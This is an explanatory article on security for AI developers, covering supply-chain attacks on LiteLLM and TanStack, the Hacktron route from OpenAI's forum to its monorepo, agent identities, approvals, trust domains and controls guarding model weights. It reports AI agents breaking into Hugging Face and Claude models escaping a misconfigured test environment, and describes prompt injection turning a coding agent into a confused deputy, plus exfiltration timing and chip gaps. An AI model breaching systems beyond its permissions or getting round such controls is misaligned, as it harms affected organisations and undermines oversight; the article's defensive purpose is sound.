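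The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026, months before its master key leaked, depended on long-lived credentials at several points. It began with Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's build pipeline. Akamai (2026) reports that attackers stole an access token from Trivy's build system and used it three weeks later, on 19 March. They then added malware to the scanner. LiteLLM's pipeline downloaded the altered version automatically because its developers had not specified which version to use.

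LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff, say in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that all the pipeline's steps ran in a shared environment, which held permanent credentials for publishing releases. The scanner didn't need these credentials but could read them. On 24 March the attackers used a stolen one to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), initial evidence suggested that they uploaded these directly, without going through the pipeline.

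LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and records more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the index and breaks down the time from upload to quarantine. The malware collected cloud keys, passwords and other credentials from the machines that installed it. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that some of these credentials still worked nearly five months later, including keys that one organisation said it had already replaced. That organisation may have issued new keys without disabling the old ones.

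With short-lived credentials, the Trivy token would have expired long before 19 March, and the attackers would have had to act while they still had access to Trivy's systems. LiteLLM's scanner would have had no permanent publishing token to steal. Most of the credentials taken from users' machines would have expired by the evening. But the malware could still have copied private files as soon as it ran and used any live token it found. If LiteLLM had let the scanning step request a publishing token, the attackers could still have published their versions. LiteLLM has since moved to trusted publishing and now runs its tests, scans and releases in separate environments.

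TanStack, a collection of tools for building websites, had already adopted trusted publishing when it was attacked on 11 May 2026. The attackers got malicious code into files that its release workflow reused from earlier jobs. When the workflow ran, the code obtained an identity token and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. It didn't need a stored npm token, and the workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) notes that nobody had to approve each release, so any code in the workflow could publish. Developers made the same point in discussions reported by InfoQ (2026).

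Shortening the tokens' lifetime would not have helped TanStack, since code running inside the workflow could request another. The attackers had to publish from TanStack's own build system while the workflow was running, and outside researchers noticed within about half an hour. But trusted publishing also made the malicious releases harder to distinguish from real ones. GitHub says people watch for packages that suddenly stop using trusted publishing, because this may mean somebody is publishing with a stolen token. That check would have missed TanStack's malicious versions, but it could catch a direct upload like the one in the LiteLLM attack if the project had used trusted publishing before.

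PyPI advises maintainers to treat a trusted publisher as carefully as an API token. It recommends a separate publishing job that only fetches the finished package and uploads it, with a named person approving each run. Malware in the build or test job then can't request a publishing token. The malware can still alter the package before the publishing job fetches it, so the approver needs a way to check the package's contents.

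## How much one credential or account can reach

A token that expires after fifteen minutes can still give an attacker access to all of a company's systems and data during that time. The harm depends on what the token's owner allowed it to access and what the attacker finds there.

### Permission and reach

A permission is access deliberately given to an identity, such as the right to read one folder or publish one package. In the 1975 article that set out open design, Saltzer and Schroeder also proposed that every program and user should work with only the permissions their job requires. They called this least privilege and compared it to the military rule that people learn only what they need to know.

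An identity's reach includes what its permissions allow and whatever an attacker could get to from there. For example, a contractor may have permission to read one folder of build logs. If one of those logs contains a database password, the contractor's reach includes the database, and any credentials stored there extend it further. Nobody chose to grant this access, and it doesn't appear in any list of permissions. The contractor's reach can also grow without any change to their account, for example if a colleague on another team adds a line of code that prints a password to the log.

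A single credential can give broad access without any further steps. In March 2025, GitGuardian warned an xAI employee that their public GitHub code contained a key to the company's models. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. It gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some apparently made for work with data from SpaceX and Tesla. That July, an employee of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, published a script containing another xAI key, which Krebs reported gave access to at least 52 models.

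These keys let strangers send questions to the models, which is less serious than letting them copy the weights. But a stranger could have studied an unreleased model, or tried to extract company information from a model trained on it. A script usually needs only one or two models. If xAI had issued keys that worked for only two, each leak would have exposed two models instead of more than 50, even if the keys had still leaked and stayed valid for just as long.

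### Six systems and the links between them

Engineers can work out reach by drawing their systems as a graph. Each system is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if somebody who controls A can get into B. An imaginary AI developer might have six systems and six arrows:

1. Public forum → staff sign-in. Employees log in to the forum with their work accounts, and a flaw lets whoever controls the forum act as them.
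2. Staff sign-in → coding agent. An employee's account opens that employee's agent.
3. Staff sign-in → code repository. The same account opens the repository in a browser.
4. Coding agent → code repository. The agent has a stored connection to the code.
5. Code repository → build pipeline. The pipeline follows instructions kept in the repository, so anyone who can change them controls it.
6. Build pipeline → weights store. The pipeline can read the weights because it tests each release on the real model.

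An attacker in the forum can reach any system that the arrows lead to, directly or through other systems. The forum has only one arrow, to the staff sign-in, but the sign-in has arrows to the coding agent and the repository. The repository leads to the pipeline, and the pipeline leads to the weights store, so the attacker can reach all five other systems.

If the company tests its releases on a small dummy model and removes the pipeline's access to the real weights, an attacker who starts from the forum can still reach the sign-in, agent, repository and pipeline, but no longer the weights store. The table shows the result of removing each link on its own.

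| Link removed | Systems an attacker can still reach from the forum |
|---|---|
| None | Sign-in, agent, repository, pipeline, weights |
| Forum → sign-in | None |
| Sign-in → agent | Sign-in, repository, pipeline, weights |
| Sign-in → repository | Sign-in, agent, repository, pipeline, weights |
| Agent → repository | Sign-in, agent, repository, pipeline, weights |
| Repository → pipeline | Sign-in, agent, repository |
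| Pipeline → weights | Sign-in, agent, repository, pipeline |

Removing the agent's connection to the repository changes nothing, because the employee's account still opens the repository directly. The company could spend months securing its agents without reducing what an attacker can reach from the forum. Cutting the link from the forum to the sign-in gives the best result in the table, but it does nothing against an attacker who starts by tricking an employee out of a password. Cutting the link from the pipeline to the weights protects the weights from an attacker who starts at any of the other five systems.

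Some links are harder to get through than others. If an attacker had an even chance at each link, the chance of reaching the weights by the shortest route, which has four links, would be one in 16, or about 6%. The extra route through the coding agent raises it to about 8%. This calculation assumes that success at one link doesn't affect the chances at the next. In practice one stolen password often opens several links, which leaves the company with fewer barriers than its diagram suggests. The independence of the barriers therefore matters at least as much as their number. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the company is designing its systems so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once.

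A graph also includes only the links somebody knows about. The company in the example would probably have left out the arrow from the forum to the sign-in, because it came from a flaw. Brockman says OpenAI continuously uses its models to search its own systems for attack paths, identities with too much access, and unintended trust between systems. He doesn't give figures for what the searches have found. Attackers can run similar searches, although they usually start with less information about how the systems connect.

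### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

Hacktron reached OpenAI's main repository in July 2026 by a path much like the one through the first four systems in the example. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) gives a timeline of what the researchers did.

They began with OpenAI's community forum, which runs on discussion software called Discourse. On 23 July they started examining how the forum handled uploaded images, and early on 25 July they used a flaw in its image-processing software to take control of the forum.

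People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. A separate mistake in configuring OpenAI's sign-in system let whoever controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in there, along with their accounts for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The account holders didn't have to click on anything or do anything else, according to Plumb (2026) in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*. OpenAI has not publicly described the sign-in flaw, The Hacker News reports.

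The researchers took over the account of an employee who had connected Codex to OpenAI's private code on GitHub, which let them use Codex to open a pull request in the company's internal monorepo. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review, and a monorepo is a single repository that holds the code of many projects. Theirs was number 1,186,742. GitHub numbers a repository's pull requests and issue reports in one sequence, so people and agents had already created more than a million of them there.

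The last two steps apparently required no flaw. Codex accepted the employee's account and GitHub accepted Codex, as OpenAI had set them up to do. The forum could therefore provide a route to OpenAI's code without itself having permission to read it.

The whole process took less than 72 hours, most of which the researchers spent on the forum. They controlled the forum by 06:00 UTC on 25 July and had stopped all testing by about 15:30. In between, they wrote and submitted a report to OpenAI, took over the employee's account and opened the pull request.

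These events almost certainly happened in July, although Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, puts them in June. The researchers' July timeline gives hours as well as dates, and Discourse published a security notice on 28 July. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, also places the events in late July.

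The researchers chose a harmless pull request to prove their access without learning anything sensitive. Plumb writes that they didn't read OpenAI's source code or test how much further they could go. The case shows that an attacker could get from the forum to the repository, but not whether they could have changed the main code or reached the build pipeline. rootxharsh and colleagues say that they could in theory also have reached whatever other services each employee had connected to ChatGPT and Codex, such as Slack and email.

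OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the initial report, and on 1 September it paid the researchers $6,500. It said the payment was for the flaw on its own side, because its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded tests of the forum. OpenAI had some reason to exclude the forum, since Discourse hosts it, but the attack crossed from one company's systems into the other's. In November OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron to test the connections between its systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

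Trent argues that the case was mainly a failure of identity management, and that the headlines gave too much attention to Claude, the AI model that helped the researchers write their attack on the forum. Either updating the image software or fixing the sign-in would have blocked this route, but the sign-in was the more important repair because it also protects staff accounts from later flaws in the forum. Claude's part still matters because, if models make it quicker to break into minor systems, a company has to expect attackers to start from more of them.

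### Why merge rules don't stop reading

GitHub grants access to whole repositories, so anyone who can read one file in a monorepo can read every other file and the full history. Developers can tell Git to fetch only certain folders to save time and disk space, but their accounts can still fetch the rest. A company can limit an app to selected repositories and decide whether it may read or write, but as Plumb explains, these settings don't limit which directories the app can read within a repository.

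GitHub does have finer controls on changes. A company can require passing tests and approval from the people responsible for a folder before anyone merges a change into the main code. These rules apply only to merging, so they don't stop anyone from copying the code. If OpenAI had such rules on its monorepo, they would have kept the researchers' pull request out of the main code but would not have stopped the researchers from reading the rest.

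Merge rules don't always stop proposed code from running. Build pipelines often test a change before anyone approves it, which means running the code. If the test job has access to a valuable credential, someone who can only propose changes may be able to obtain it. This is another reason to give test jobs no publishing credentials and no access to the weights.

### The case for one repository

In a 2016 article, Google engineers Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg explained why the company keeps most of its code in a single repository. A developer can change a shared library and every program that uses it in one step. Teams can find and reuse each other's code, and don't have to work out which version of a library each project needs. Coding agents also benefit, because they can search all the code and see what else a change would affect.

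A monorepo also has some security advantages. The security team can manage one list of people with access, one set of merge rules and one scanner, and can fix dangerous code everywhere at once. A company with 400 repositories must maintain 400 sets of rules. If it gets 1% of them wrong, four repositories are badly protected, and the team may not know which.

The drawback of a monorepo is how much one account can open. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, told Plumb that monorepos concentrate risk when an identity has broad access, though they aren't dangerous in themselves. A coding agent makes this worse because it can find the important parts of a large codebase much faster than a person searching by hand. Avakian advises against keeping code that needs different levels of trust in the same monorepo.

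Google built its own storage system, which can restrict access to individual files. Potvin and Levenberg wrote that Google used this to protect some of its most valuable algorithms. Git and GitHub lack these read boundaries, but a company with enough engineers can build a monorepo that has them. Most companies would find it much cheaper to move a small amount of sensitive code into a second repository.

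Keeping training recipes in their own repository seems reasonable for an AI developer, since most of its code is routine and relatively few people work on the recipes. Suppose 2,000 employees can read the monorepo, and 60 of them need the recipes. Moving the recipes to a separate repository cuts the number of accounts that can open them from 2,000 to 60. If a thief has a one-in-10,000 chance of stealing any given account in a month, the monthly chance of stealing one that opens the recipes falls from about 18% to 0.6%.

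A flaw in the sign-in system greatly reduces this benefit because it exposes many accounts at once. If 5% of employees had used the company's forum, a flaw like the one at OpenAI would expose about 100 accounts. If recipe developers used the forum as often as everyone else, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of the 60 developers' accounts was exposed. The separate repository would still slow the attacker down, because they would have to find the right account. To stop them, the repository would have to require something that the ordinary sign-in can't supply, such as a physical security key.

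The separate repository also adds to daily work, because a change that affects both the recipes and the shared code now takes two pull requests, which somebody has to merge in the right order. Researchers may avoid this by copying recipe code into the monorepo, which undoes the separation. The company can reduce the temptation by dividing the code so that few changes affect both repositories, and can scan the monorepo for files that belong in the recipe repository.

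### Giving coding agents their own identities

An employee who connects a coding agent to the company's systems often gives it their own access, which is convenient because the agent can immediately do whatever the employee can. But employees build up permissions over years of working on different projects, and an agent usually needs very few of them for any one task.

Avakian told Plumb that security teams should start with the credential an agent uses rather than the agent itself. The credential may be the employee's own login token, an account made for a program, or a key created for another purpose. The team can then check which repositories the credential can read and write, and whether it can change automated workflows, read secrets or reach other connected systems. Avakian recommends testing the agent's effective access, meaning what it can actually do, because a written policy records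 only what somebody believed they had granted.

He also recommends giving agents dedicated identities, with short-lived credentials and the narrowest repository permissions possible. For example, an engineer may be able to read 40 repositories, change 12 of them, and use the company's email and chat. An agent fixing a bug in one command-line tool might need to change one repository and read two others. With its own identity, it could have only that access.

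Giving a coding agent its own narrow identity helps most when somebody tricks the agent. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its legitimate access on behalf of somebody who lacks it. An agent can become one by reading a bug report that contains hidden instructions. With an engineer's full access, it could search 40 repositories and email out what it found. With an identity limited to three repositories, it could still reveal or damage the code in those three, so the narrower access limits the harm but doesn't prevent the trick.

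An AI agent can cause harm without any outside attacker. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, partly by using credentials that others had left exposed online, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

When people with different permissions share an agent, it should also be limited to what both it and the current user are allowed to do. Otherwise, if the agent can read the payroll code and any employee can give it instructions, every employee can read the payroll code through it. If a user can open repositories A, B and C, and the agent can open B, C and D, the agent should work only with B and C for that user. GitHub follows this rule when an app acts on a user's behalf.

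Restricting an agent's access makes it less useful, partly because it can no longer search unfamiliar code freely for the cause of a problem. An agent limited to three repositories will fail if the bug is in a fourth. The engineer then has to request more access, and after many such requests may ask for access to everything. One compromise is to let agents read all the routine code but change only what the task involves. That works for code that outsiders could read without serious harm to the company, but it doesn't protect training recipes, which lose their value once outsiders read them.

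A narrow identity for the agent also offers less protection against someone who has stolen the employee's account, because the thief may have the employee's own access as well. In the graph, removing the agent's link to the repository likewise left the direct link in place. In the Hacktron case, the researchers reached GitHub through Codex, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether the stolen account would also have given them direct access to GitHub. If not, a narrower connection for Codex could have kept them out of the monorepo, or at least limited them to a small part of the company's code.

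### Approval by two people

Some actions are so damaging that no single account should be able to carry them out. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle "separation of privilege". If a lock needs two keys and different people hold them, no single accident, deception or betrayal can open it. Their examples were a bank's safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

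An AI developer might require a second person's approval before anyone copies model weights out of storage, publishes a release or changes who has access to either. A system enforces this by holding each request until someone other than the requester approves it.

Requiring two accounts to publish a release can greatly reduce the risk that an attacker publishes one. Suppose 50 engineers can publish a release, and an attacker has a one-in-1,000 chance of controlling any given engineer's account in a particular week. If one account is enough, the attacker has about a 4.9% chance of being able to publish that week. If publishing takes two accounts, the chance is about 0.12%, roughly 40 times lower.

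But this calculation assumes that accounts are stolen independently. Hacktron's researchers could have taken over the account of any employee who had logged in to the forum. An attacker with that access could make a request from one employee's account and approve it from another's, so a second approval through the same sign-in would add little protection. It would add much more if the approver had to confirm the specific request with a physical security key, which an attacker can't copy by taking over an account.

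Coding agents with their own identities can weaken two-person approval. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but an engineer can tell an agent to write a change and then approve the result. GitHub may then record an author and a separate reviewer even though only one person was involved. A thief with the engineer's account could do the same. To prevent this, the company has to record who instructed the agent and stop that person from approving its work. GitHub included such a restriction for its own coding agent, Copilot, in 2025.

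Approval also depends on the approver's attention. Somebody who receives forty requests a day, most of them routine, will soon approve them without reading. A company can require approval only for a few serious actions, and show the approver in plain terms what each would do, such as which files would be copied and where. When an agent has written a large code change, the approver may not realistically be able to check every line. They can at least confirm that a colleague really asked for it, which would catch a thief using the colleague's account.

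### Temporary elevation

Many people need powerful access only occasionally. With temporary elevation, they have ordinary permissions by default and request more for a particular task. The system grants the extra permissions for a set time, perhaps two hours, and then removes them.

A program whose token expires can usually get another with the same permissions, but after a temporary elevation of access ends, a new token won't include the extra permissions.

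An engineer who maintains the weights store might need full control of it for three of the roughly 730 hours in a month. Permanent access would leave that control available to a thief for the other 727 hours as well. With temporary elevation, which grants full control only when the engineer needs it, a thief who took over the account at a random moment would have about a 0.4% chance of having full control at that moment.

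A time limit on elevated access isn't enough, because a thief could wait for the engineer's next elevation or request one. If a colleague has to approve each request, the thief has to deceive a second person, who may question a request for the weights at 3 a.m. Even if the company approves low-risk requests automatically, it can notify the engineer of each one on a separate device, and the engineer will notice a request they didn't make. The requests also leave a record of who uses each permission. If somebody hasn't requested a permission for a year, the company can probably take away their right to request it.

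If the sign-in service breaks, the engineer who could repair it may be unable to request the access they need. Companies usually keep an emergency account for this that bypasses the normal approval process. Its credentials have to stay valid for a long time and give broad access, so it is the kind of account that least privilege is meant to eliminate. A company can reduce the danger by keeping the credentials offline in a sealed container, alerting several people whenever anyone uses them and replacing them afterwards. It also has to test the account now and then to make sure the password still works.

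## Keeping training systems apart from released software

In the six-system example, removing the build pipeline's access to the real weights protected the weights from an attacker who started in any of the other systems. An AI developer can do the same on a larger scale by separating the systems that train models from those that build and publish software.

### Trust domains

A trust domain is a set of systems that accept one another's identities. If a company's code repository, build servers and training cluster all accept the same staff sign-in, they form one domain. An attacker who fakes or steals a sign-in may then get into any of them.

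A company that runs its own models for customers has reason to keep at least three domains separate. The training domain holds the datasets, the training recipes and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a training run saves as it goes. The serving domain runs finished models and answers requests. The product domain holds the code for apps and command-line tools, and the pipeline that publishes them. An app sends its requests to the serving domain over the internet, as a customer's program would, so nothing in the product domain needs the weights.

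*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI developers. The NIST catalogue describes several degrees of physical separation, from different racks in one room to different geographical locations. But two systems in different cities can still share a trust domain if the same password opens both. The table compares real separation with nominal separation, which looks similar on a diagram.

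| | Nominal separation | Real separation |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | Two account names under one sign-in | Each domain has its own sign-in and refuses the other's tokens |
| Networks | Different address ranges, with traffic allowed between them | No route between them except a controlled transfer point |
| Keys | Different folders under one master key | Each domain has its own master key |
| Administrators | One team can change the rules on both sides | Neither side's administrators can change the other's rules |

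The last row is easy to overlook. If a company puts training in one cloud account and products in another, but both belong to the same parent account, whoever controls the parent can usually grant themselves access to either. A small company without enough people for two teams of administrators can still give the same people separate accounts, laptops and security keys for each domain. This protects against a stolen account but not against a dishonest administrator.

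Developers can test a whole domain the same way they test a repository, by imagining that it has leaked. If the company published everything in its product domain tonight, including old commits, build logs and working credentials, what could a stranger open in the training domain?

A stranger who obtains the product domain's credentials should gain no access to the training systems, even if they learn a lot about the products. Engineers can check this by collecting every credential in the product domain and trying it on the training systems. They should test from both inside and outside the product network, since some systems accept only internal connections. They should then remove any access they find, such as a cost dashboard token that also reads the training cluster's logs.

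The question covers only a stranger who reads product code. An attacker who can change that code may get further if the training cluster runs any of it. For example, if the cluster automatically installs the newest version of a logging library that the product team maintains, the attacker can publish a new version, and the cluster will run it with access to the checkpoints. LiteLLM's pipeline installed an altered security scanner in much the same way. So the company also has to check which code from the product domain runs in the training domain, and pin that code to specific versions.

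### Splitting the code and the configuration

In a separated design, product code imports nothing from training code. If a command-line tool imports even one function from the training library, the build pipeline needs read access to that library, and a build tool may copy the rest of the library into the package.

Some code belongs on both sides. Training requires a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a command-line tool might use the same tokenizer to estimate what a request will cost. The company can put code like this in a third, shared repository and write it as if it will be published. The training domain should accept only reviewed versions, for the same reason as with the logging library.

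The company can enforce the import rule by denying the build pipeline read access to the training repository. A forbidden import then causes the build to fail, whereas a rule in a style guide depends on a reviewer noticing the violation.

Configuration needs a similar split. The settings for an imaginary model might look like this:

| Setting | In the training or serving domain | In product repositories |
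|---|---|---|
| Cluster address | `node7.train.example` | Nothing |
| Dataset path | `/data/licensed-speech-v4` | Nothing |
| Model name | `heron-3-rl-v7` | `assistant-large` |
| Service address | Internal addresses of the serving machines | The public API address |

The product requests `assistant-large`, and the serving domain maps that name to the current model. Engineers can replace the model without changing the product's code, and a leaked product repository doesn't reveal how many versions came before or what kind of training they had. If engineers add a new public name to the code before launch, a leak could still reveal an unannounced model. The product can avoid this by fetching the list of available models from the service each time it starts.

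If every internal address ends in `.train.example`, the company can add that ending to its scanner's rules, just as it can add a distinctive prefix for internal keys. Product repositories can then reject any upload that contains the ending.

### Separate keys for training, evaluation and serving

Training, evaluation and serving use the same weights for different purposes. A training job reads datasets and writes checkpoints. An evaluation job reads one checkpoint and writes test scores. A serving machine reads only released models. If all three shared one encryption key, a thief who stole it from a serving machine could also decrypt every unreleased checkpoint.

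Evaluation needs particular care because it often involves running code that a model has just written, sometimes to test the model's hacking skills. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models under evaluation got into real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a supplier had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the models internet access. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so isolating the environment mattered more than usual.

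OpenAI tightened its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company now requires stronger isolation for any job that runs model-written code, and has designed its network controls so that one compromised job or supporting service can't by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. The network controls address the weakness in the Anthropic case, where the boundary depended too much on one environment's settings.

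### The one-way transfer

The training domain still has to hand over finished models, and in a careful design it does so through a single transfer service. An engineer writes a manifest, which lists each file to send along with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A second person reviews and signs the manifest. The service checks the signature and the hashes, then copies only the listed files. The receiving side can't request a file or open a connection into the training domain.

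With a manifest of files allowed through, a file that nobody has considered stays in the training domain. If the release needs that file, the model fails to start and an engineer adds it to the manifest. If the company instead blocked only the files it knew to be sensitive, a new kind of sensitive file would pass until somebody thought to block it.

A data diode, a link that physically carries data only one way, can enforce the direction of data flow in hardware. One example is an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) combines data diodes with strict partitioning in a design for data centres that run valuable models.

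A diode pointing out of the training domain stops outsiders from sending commands in. It doesn't stop malware or a dishonest employee already inside from sending data out, because it allows outbound traffic. The manifest and the second reviewer have to guard against that risk.

Data also has to enter the training domain, and web pages or purchased datasets may contain text that an attacker has planted to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing what the screening flags. They concede that no available screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. A training domain therefore needs controls on what enters as well as what leaves, and the controls on what leaves are easier to build because a hash check gives a definite result.

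### One checkpoint crosses the boundary

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 terabyte. It might travel from training to users as follows:

1. The training job saves a checkpoint and encrypts it with the training domain's key. Besides the weights, the checkpoint contains numbers that the job needs in order to resume after a failure, which can bring the total to about 7 terabytes.
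2. An evaluation job gets permission to read this checkpoint for a few hours. It returns test scores, and its permission then expires.
3. An engineer copies only the weights into 200 new files of 5 gigabytes each. The manifest lists these files, a description of the model's structure, and the tokenizer. The other 6 terabytes stay behind, as do the training settings and the list of datasets.
4. A colleague compares the manifest with the approved release and signs it with a physical security key.
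5. The transfer service checks the manifest, encrypts the files again with the serving domain's key and copies them across.
6. A serving machine proves which hardware and software it is running. It then receives the decryption key and loads the weights.
7. An operator makes `assistant-large` refer to the new model. No file in the product domain changes.

If the whole product domain leaked, outsiders would find only a model name and an address that are already public. An attacker in the serving domain could gain much more, because the weights are now there, on machines that constantly answer requests from outsiders.

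### Protecting weights in use

A developer can reduce the risk to its weights by keeping fewer copies. Serving a popular model takes many copies, but researchers often don't need their own. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for tools that would let researchers work without direct access to the weights, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). A researcher might submit an experiment to such a tool and get back only the results.

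Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but chips have to decrypt them before computing with them. The developer can still use remote attestation to ensure that only suitable machines get the key. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip records fingerprints of the software that loads and signs the record with its private key. A key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can read, so a thief who copies the encrypted files to another computer can't use them.

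Attestation confirms that a machine is running approved software, but approved software can have flaws. Thiergart and colleagues also describe gaps in the chips on sale. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection and code checking depend on a secure area in the computer's main processor, so the AI chip can't protect the weights on its own. The manufacturers don't claim that their chips resist physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several individually approved operations to export data.

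The draft standard would put the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that run only tested and signed code. Nobody could write and run code interactively there, although much of today's research is done that way. Other experiments, including those that AI models design and carry out, would run in confined environments outside the enclaves.

### Limits on outbound data

Model weights are large, and a developer can use this against a thief by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the rate:

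time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

A 1-terabyte file contains 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it takes a little over 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is common in data centres. It takes about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

A thief may be able to shorten this by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. That could reduce the file to 250 gigabytes, with some loss of quality, and the time needed to take it out to 23 days.

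The limit also has to leave room for the model's answers. A service that produces a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, sends out 4 megabytes of text per second. At that rate, 1 terabyte leaves in under three days. However, a thief who used the whole allowance would block customers' answers, and somebody would soon notice. If only 5% of the allowance were spare, the theft would take about 58 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's working from its responses before they leave the enclave, or by sending summaries of results instead of raw data.

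They want the limit built into hardware so that it holds even if the attacker controls the software. They acknowledge that it works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs. For the same reason, an outbound limit does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. A 20-kilobyte description of a training recipe can cross the 1-megabit-per-second connection in 0.16 seconds.

Strict limits also make it harder to train one model across several sites, because the sites must constantly exchange large amounts of data. The draft requires each enclave to stay within one building and larger transfers to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues say this may rule out training across several sites, and list it as an open question. One speculative alternative is to synchronise the sites once a day by carrying disks between them.

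In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had introduced preliminary limits on outbound data from the systems that hold its weights. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, so they presumably weren't low enough yet. The work had already required the company to find out where data was flowing, which made suspicious transfers easier to detect. A developer that can't yet cap its traffic could get much of this benefit by measuring it.

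### Security levels

Developers usually describe their plans for protecting weights using the five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024. Each level is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop most professionals who make opportunistic attacks. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state agencies, and Level 5 should stop those agencies' top-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues describe the Level 5 attacker as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

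The levels are based on a survey of 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the approach to algorithmic secrets, with 44 ways to attack them and a separate set of five levels. Separating training from products keeps recipes out of product repositories, but it doesn't stop researchers from talking about them.

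The draft from Thiergart and colleagues is a first attempt to turn Level 5 into detailed requirements. Their group, the SL5 Task Force, wants leading developers to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to arrange. It includes no public-facing systems because it is meant mainly for a developer whose models mostly do research inside the company.

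RAND has designed a secure data centre for running trained models, and says developers could build one with existing technology. But its software is fixed and its connections are limited, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It wouldn't suit an ordinary chatbot, whose developer may want to update the software every week.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models adequately against cyberattack. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. ASIS International reports that it covers physical infrastructure as well as models, throughout a model's life. A company that signs the code chooses a security goal, then takes measures to meet it. These include preventing unauthorised network access, protecting unreleased weights and guarding against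 insiders, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says that appropriate measures will often have to at least match the state of the art.

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that providers can also comply by other means. EU law therefore requires adequate protection but not any particular measure in the code. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules only since 2 August 2026.

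California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights, and to follow it. The law doesn't specify how they must arrange their networks, so a developer could comply with a fairly modest plan.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its framework for both the EU code and SB 53, says that the company encrypts weights in storage and in transit, monitors them continuously, and controls access with measures such as approval by several people. The framework doesn't say how separate the weights are from the systems that build OpenAI's apps, so readers can't use it to answer the question about publishing the product domain.

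In 2024, the US standards agency NIST issued guidance on secure development of AI models, SP 800-218A. It recommends protecting weights in the same way as source code and giving people as little direct access to them as possible. The guidance is voluntary, though companies often cite NIST documents in contracts and audits.

### What developers promise

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties security to what a model can do. A model that could seriously help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon calls for "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's Level 2 with additional measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. A model that has substantially sped up AI research calls for Level 3. A model that can replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost calls for Level 4, which may include isolating the weights.

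Google DeepMind commits to the goals of RAND's levels but not to the concrete measures RAND lists for each. It can accept a lower level if its security matches what others apply to similar models, or if it decides that publishing the weights would do more good than harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the higher standard but criticises how much the framework leaves to the company's judgement.

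Anthropic's security promises have become less binding and more specific. Its earlier policy required "ASL-3" security for certain models, meaning strong protection against most attackers trying to steal the weights. Version 3.0, from February 2026, put new security goals in a public roadmap. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these goals aren't hard commitments, though Anthropic says missing them would reflect poorly on it.

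In its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements by July 2027. The company keeps parts of the roadmap confidential to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable but means outsiders can't judge how hard the list is to complete.

### What is in place

Anthropic's report from May 2025, when it first applied ASL-3 security, is the fullest public account of security measures in use and describes more than 100 new controls. Employees who need access to weights have to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access then expires. Repositories containing weights or security systems require signed commits and additional reviews of some changes. Partners that run Anthropic's models have to keep them logically separate from their other systems.

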